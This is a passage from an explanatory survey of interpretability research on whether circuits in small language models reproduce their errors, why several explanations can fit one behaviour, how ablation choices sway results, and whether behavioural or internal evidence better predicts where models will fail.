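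A more serious objection is that the model often prefers a wrong answer by only a small margin. If it barely preferred the wrong name, any small disturbance could reverse the choice, and an ablation is a large disturbance. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each wrong answer with a right one that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The table shows the percentage of answers that circuits reproduced. EAP-IG is an automated method that estimates how much each connection matters. In the docstring task, the model continues a Python function's documentation with the next argument.

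| | All right answers | Right answers, matched margins | Wrong answers, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads | 99.5 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6 | 56.7 | 69.4 |
| Science questions (Llama), EAP-IG | 80.0 | 46.7 | 54.9 |

For Llama's science questions, close calls explain the gap, since the circuit reproduced narrow right answers no better than narrow wrong ones. For IOI, they explain only part of it. The 26-head circuit kept nearly all the narrow right answers and reversed most of the narrow wrong ones, whereas a random disturbance would reverse both about equally often. The ablation must have removed something that pushes the model towards its mistakes.

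The docstring circuit shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's errors at least as well as its successes, although this one missed about a third of both. A small gap between the two rates can also mean that the circuit reproduces successes poorly. With a different ablation method, the gap for a hand-made docstring circuit shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because the circuit no longer reproduced many of the model's right answers.

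### Finding what the circuit left out

To find the missing influence, Zhang and colleagues added heads to the 26-head circuit at particular positions in the sentence, choosing additions that restored errors without losing many right answers. They tested the resulting 63 additions on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Simply raising the subject's score reproduced 20%, so the added heads did more than make the circuit output "John" more often.

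The additions also helped Zhang and colleagues discover that the model uses information about the object being given, which the three-step algorithm ignores. In one of their examples, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and the model wrongly names Courtney as the recipient. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads collect from the object with information from a version of the sentence about a snack. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had allowed it to reproduce. When they repeated this with the output of the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object evidently affects how strongly the model avoids the subject's name, although the researchers don't know which feature of the object matters.

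The extended circuit has more than three times as many parts as the published one and still misses a quarter of the errors. But the experiment shows why the published circuit missed the errors. Researchers found that circuit by looking for heads with a large average effect, and the object's influence hardly affects the average because it rarely changes the answer.

### Four ways to have more than one explanation

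Even if a circuit reproduced every answer, other circuits might do so too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These procedures give the same outputs but have different intermediate steps, which a researcher might hope to find inside the network.

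Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of explaining how a network computes XOR, and neither gave a single answer. In the first, they looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, then worked out which logical operation each neuron could be performing. In the second, they started from a known algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always had the same effect on the output.

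| What might be unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly |
| The algorithm's location | The two algorithms fitted in 159 different ways |

An obvious objection is that XOR is too simple. It has only four possible inputs (apart from noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations did fall as the researchers trained networks on more tasks, up to four, which supports the objection. But it rose with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five. Language models are vastly larger than these networks and also do far more, so we can't tell from this experiment which effect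 is stronger in them.

### Two circuits for the same sentence

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the first kind of non-uniqueness in GPT-2 itself. After finding one IOI circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about 4% of the combined total. Both chose the right name every time. In 20 searches of this kind, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

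They also found a chain of just three connections that got 86.7% of prompts right. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. The head appears to be one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. In this experiment everything outside the chain contributed zero, so the head received no information about where to attend and probably spread its attention evenly. John's name occurs twice and Mary's once, so the head would lower John's score more and leave Mary ahead.

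If that explanation is right, the chain works by counting names, without the name movers or S-inhibition heads. Its accuracy should then fall to about chance when each name occurs twice, a case the full model still handles well. That drop would be good evidence that the ablation made the chain possible and that the model doesn't usually work this way.

Searches find different circuits for the same task partly because their criteria are too loose. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and scored circuits only on choosing the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their connections. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful and affect the output, but that researchers shouldn't call any one of them *the* mechanism for a task.

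### What to put in place of a removed part

All these tests depend on what researchers substitute for the activations they remove to neutralise the rest of the model. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses an average, and resample ablation uses the activations from another input. Optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to do the least harm to the model's performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model.

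The choice can completely change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 neurons whose removal had the most effect to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect also carried over to reworded questions and to new ones. These results might reasonably have suggested that the selected neurons hold information about capitals.

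Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons were doing nearly the same thing for every question, with activations that had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12. The model needed this constant signal, but removing it doesn't show how the model works out which capital is correct.

The two results don't contradict each other. Zero ablation showed that the model depends on these neurons being active, and resampling showed that it doesn't matter which capital question they are responding to. Only the resampling result helps determine whether the neurons store facts about particular cities. Comparing them with random neurons could not show whether they store such facts or just supply a constant signal, because random neurons do neither.

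Yavuz also tested two-step questions in three other small models. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answered Scar. When he replaced 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about who the main character is, the preferred answer changed to Simba. He tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model only slightly preferred its original answer, so whether a mechanism looks unique may depend partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

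The choice of ablation method can also change results for whole circuits. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), docstring circuits from two models scored zero when tested with mean instead of resample ablation, while a third model's circuit for the same task kept 92% accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits tested with resample ablation seemed to work slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them than on other ranges. This advantage vanished with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But zero ablation also destroyed most of the circuits' accuracy, leaving little room for an advantage to show.

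Some findings hold up when the method changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit using four kinds of replacement and reports that the ranking remained stable. Such a result is more trustworthy than one that depends on a single replacement value.

### Replies to the problem

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could use any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which procedure the model follows.

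Another reply is to set stricter criteria for an explanation. The simplest is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation. They also see little reason to reject a circuit for having one more component than another. They think it is more promising to require reasons for leaving components out, or to combine several criteria.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes five criteria for judging an explanation of a model's behaviour. The explanation should correctly estimate how much each component affects the output and cover most of the behaviour. It should stay the same when researchers change a random seed or reword the input. The components it identifies should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Finally, people should be able to use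 the explanation, for instance to predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues say that no single criterion is enough, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

An extra criterion rules out explanations only if some of them fail it. For example, IOI circuits that looked almost equally good on right answers differed widely on wrong ones. Two circuits that pass all five tests equally well are still competing explanations.

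Evidence from different methods can also support a claim more strongly than repeated use of one method. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and patching can put the model into a state that no real input would produce, so the two are unlikely to mislead in the same way. In Li and colleagues' shuffle-tracking models, probing and patching indicated the same algorithm for each model, though another mechanism that predicted the same results from both methods would also fit.

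### Using failures to test circuits

Behavioural and internal evidence can therefore both leave several explanations open, though not the same ones. Behaviour can't separate procedures that give the same answers, as with Anderson's pictures and descriptions. Internal evidence can sometimes separate those, but may leave several possible circuits or several readings of one circuit. It also depends on choices, such as the replacement value, that researchers don't have to make when they just give the model a question.

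Failures are a useful check on circuits. A proposed algorithm predicts answers for inputs the researchers never tried, and anyone can compare those predictions with the full model's answers without ablating anything. Repeating both names was a good test because the three-step algorithm predicted that the model would guess. The result counted against the algorithm as a complete account, no matter how faithful the circuit had looked. Inferring how the model works from its failures is also easier here than from behaviour alone, because the circuit supplies a specific candidate with specific predictions, which is usually missing.

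The same approach could help researchers choose between the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found. The full model made no errors on their test prompts, so the circuits had no mistakes to reproduce. Researchers could look for harder or stranger sentences on which the circuits give different answers, then check which circuit agrees with the full model. If one circuit repeatedly gave the model's wrong answers and the other didn't, that would be strong evidence for the first. If both repeatedly gave the right answer where the model gave a wrong one, both would be leaving out something that affects the model's choice.

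## Which predicts new failures better, behaviour or internals?

Behavioural and internal evidence can each fit several mechanisms, but researchers can test both by using them to predict which new inputs a model will get wrong, then running the model to check. They can score the predictions without knowing the true mechanism. A good score doesn't prove that a proposed mechanism is right, though, because a predictor can rely on something that tends to accompany failure without causing it.

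### Checking whether the model used its usual mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's wrong answers from how it produces right ones. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least a partial mechanism. They changed each task's questions in two ways that left the correct method the same but lowered the model's accuracy.

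| Task | What the model has to do | Two changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives an object | Names in Chinese; reworded question | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| RAVEL | Name a city's country | Different language; unusual examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
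| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | New option labels; a misleading extra option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to recognise Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded request | 97% | 96%; 92% |

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model reached an answer in its usual way. For example, when Llama names a city's country, it appears to find the country, store it in its activations at the city's name, and output it later.

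1. Using ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of the activations that holds the country.
2. Ask a new question, note the model's answer, and save that part of its activations.
3. Run the model on several ordinary questions about other cities, each time replacing the same part with the saved copy.
4. Count how often the model now gives the answer it gave to the new question.

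A high count suggests that the stored country produced the answer, so the method predicts that the answer is right. Suppose a prompt gives two example cities, both in Suriname, and the model then answers "Suriname" for Paris. If its activations still hold France, copying them into other questions produces "France", which differs from the model's answer and reveals the mistake. A mistake is harder to catch if it happens earlier, when the model stores the country. If the model stores Belgium for Paris and answers "Belgium", the copied activations may also produce "Belgium", and the wrong answer gets a high count.

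Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute and requires no copying. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the stored value, such as the country, from the model's activations, and used its confidence as the score. If the activations don't clearly match any country, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly.

### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC-ROC (AUC). This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

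On the changed questions, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods and performed best in eight of the ten settings. The earlier methods were confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives to its own answer, which is behavioural evidence. Correctness probes look for any difference in the activations between right and wrong answers, regardless of what the activations do.

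The clearest evidence comes from another experiment with the city task, in which both example cities were from the same country. Some countries lowered the model's accuracy much more than others. The table shows the AUC of the best confidence score and of counterfactual simulation.

| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
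| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

When the examples hardly affected the model, its confidence was as informative as its internals. With the examples from Suriname, confidence became much less useful, while counterfactual simulation worked as well as before.

Some of the advantage comes from knowing which activations to probe. On IOI sentences with Chinese names, a correctness probe on the last prompt token scored 0.607, and a probe on the activations that carry the relevant information scored 0.806. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. Value probing scored 0.611 here and was generally weaker than the other methods that used known mechanisms.

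Neither confidence nor counterfactual simulation had a clear advantage on MMLU. On the unchanged questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. With the misleading option added, confidence fell to 0.770 and counterfactual simulation rose to 0.810. Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU's questions, which range from algebra to international law, share little except their multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers how the model selects an option, but not how it works out which option is correct.

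How well counterfactual simulation works also depends on which part of the mechanism researchers choose. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a circuit can be necessary for a task and still miss most of the model's errors, as the IOI circuit did.

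These results are good evidence that a known mechanism can help predict failures, but they don't show that internals beat behaviour in general. Other researchers had already found the mechanisms, and the models were small. Huang and colleagues tried a 13-billion-parameter model on one task, but lacked the computing power to run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter one. More importantly, none of the rival methods used a record of where the model had failed before. A list of the cities that Llama usually gets wrong might have predicted many of its errors without any access to its activations.

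### A useful sign that doesn't do the work

Counterfactual simulation starts from activations that help to produce the answer. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that predicting a model's behaviour doesn't always require such activations. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on a string like "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but doesn't nest properly.

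All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. In some, the attention heads treated brackets differently at points where the nesting had gone wrong. These models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the attention pattern on familiar inputs predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, even though they were a reliable sign that a model had learned it.

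Anyone who already suspected these two rules could have told the models apart with less work by testing a few strings like "())(". The behavioural test also showed that a few models followed a third rule the researchers hadn't expected, judging the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. Internal signs are more useful when researchers can't run a test that would tell the models apart, for instance because they don't know what unusual inputs a model will receive.

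### Predicting one model's failures from another's

Predicting failures from behaviour can start with a record of what similar models get wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and grouped them mainly by which models failed them. This produced 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

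Saban tested the groups by leaving out one model at a time, rebuilding the groups from the other models, and predicting which groups the left-out model would mostly fail. Copying the failures of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88. Combining the five most similar models gave 0.84, and a majority vote of all the models gave 0.74. Similar models therefore share weaknesses beyond the tasks that almost every model tends to fail.

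Finding the most similar model normally takes some results from the new model, but not necessarily many. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, Saban could rank a new model's weaknesses fairly accurately. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks.

Some of the predicted failures may come from faulty tests. The four leading models all failed the same 836 tasks, and 809 of those came from two benchmarks, MMLU and a set of short Python exercises called MBPP. That is 71% of the MMLU questions and 91% of the Python exercises in the study. Models as strong as GPT-5.4, one of the four, normally get most such questions right, so the prompts or the marking may be at fault. In a separate set of conversations, GPT-5.4 failed almost all of one group of 21 while no other model failed any, and Saban suspects the testing software. Failures caused by a faulty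 test are easy to predict from past results, but predicting them doesn't help explain how the models work.

The method also has a limited range. For Yi-34B, an older model with sparse data, the five-model prediction scored 0.51, which is about chance. Saban cites earlier evidence that predictions of this kind get worse for models much stronger than those in the record. FailureScope predicts failure for groups of tasks, so it can't be used to check whether a particular answer is wrong.

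### Forecasting from one piece of reasoning

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to predict another model's behaviour on individual questions. The forecaster reads a question along with the other model's written reasoning and answer, then predicts either how often that model would give the same answer again or how much its answer would change if part of the question were missing. To create the training data, they ran the other model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

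They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without this training. For Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions had these rank correlations with what the model actually did:

| | Same answer again | Effect of removing text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning contains information about its future behaviour that an ordinary reading misses. The evidence supports this for repeated answers. With their main model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 when the forecaster saw the question and answer but not the reasoning. The correlation for the effect of removing text fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the reasoning added almost nothing there.

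Forecasters also did poorly on unfamiliar material. One trained on factual claims and mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.005 when predicting repeated answers on logic problems. The correlation rose to 0.438 after up to about 600 steps of further training on logic.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe failures in which a model settles on a mistaken approach early and repeats it on later attempts, so its answers can be consistent but wrong. In such cases, uncertainty early in its reasoning should predict failure better than uncertainty across the whole text. In other cases, uncertainty builds up throughout, so the whole text should be more informative. These predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. The tests used only the probabilities the models gave to their output tokens.

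### The trouble with "the keys"

An experiment with GPT-2 small shows how a simple behavioural rule can match an internal finding. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 IOI sentences and counted it as correct only if the next word it wrote was the right name. It got 61 wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They searched its 24,576 features for those that differed most between failures and successes.

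The strongest sign of failure was a feature that an automatic system had labelled as relating to cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the keys sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, whereas it should have risen if the feature was disrupting the choice of name. With four other random sets of sentences, different features were the strongest signs of failure, but the failure rate on the keys sentences stayed high, between 75% and 93%.

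This feature predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839. A rule that uses no internals, "expect failure if the object is the keys", does equally well. It flags 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, so its AUC is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{42}{61}+\frac{236}{239}\right)\approx 0.838$$

A classifier using all the activations at the same layer reached 0.929, so the internals contained more information than this one rule. A fuller behavioural rule might close the gap, since failure rates also varied among the other objects, from 0% to 16%. Nobody has tested such a rule against the activations.

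### What do activations add to outputs?

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations improve error detection when added to information from the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, which depended on whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Knowing which identifier a question was about already gave an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen, so there was little room for improvement.

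*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict a correct answer. The activations added little once the baseline included the question's difficulty and the solution's length and confidence, so a probe that seems to detect a coming mistake may be detecting a hard question. But the activations could still help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets out a useful control, which is to predict one model's errors from a different model's activations on the same question. If the other model's activations work equally well, the probe is probably detecting something about the question that any model could represent.

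### Cost and access

Some internal methods take little compute. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main analysis took about 20 minutes on a laptop. Finding a mechanism to test is usually much harder than running the analysis. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful accounts of models' internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers.

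| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of similar models | Answers | Testing many models on many tasks |
| Confidence | Probabilities of output tokens | Almost none beyond the original answer |
| Trained forecaster | Written reasoning and the model's parameters | Repeated runs for training data |
| Correctness probe | Activations | Collecting both right and wrong answers |
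| Counterfactual simulation | Activations, with the ability to change them | Finding the mechanism, then several runs per question |

Users of closed models can usually apply only the first method, though sometimes the second as well. Thoria and colleagues could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not from Claude. Levy and colleagues' forecaster learns from behaviour, but it started as a copy of the model it was predicting and did worse when it started from random parameters.

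Unlike a map of past failures, counterfactual simulation can be set up using only questions that the model answers correctly, so it could be useful when failures are rare or hard to collect.

### The missing comparison

The AUCs in these studies can't show whether behaviour or internals predict failures better, because each study predicted something different. An AUC of 0.93 in one study therefore isn't better than 0.88 in another. Huang and colleagues predicted whether an answer that a model had just given was right. Saban predicted which kinds of task another model would fail. Levy and colleagues predicted how a model would respond if someone ran it again, and didn't score whether its answers were correct.

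A direct comparison would use one model, one set of new questions and equal resources. One team would see only the model's past answers and could test it further. The other would see its activations on the same past questions. The new questions should differ from the old ones in ways that neither team knows in advance. Both teams would record their predictions for each new question before anyone ran the model on it, and a third set of predictions would combine the two kinds of evidence. Long addition would be a good place to start, because researchers have already proposed a behavioural rule, based on counting close carries, and an internal account of how the model estimates them.

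*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest test of this question, a competition based on mathematical olympiad problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and a type of change, such as new numbers, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which method predicts better.

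Entrants to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* may use activations, token probabilities and behavioural statistics together, so a winning entry may not show which of them mattered. To separate the behavioural evidence from the internal evidence, the organisers would need to rerun the best entries with one kind removed. The rules also forbid extra labelled data about the types of change in the final validation set, which limits how detailed a record of past failures entrants can build. The competition's website lists a workshop for 11 December 2026.
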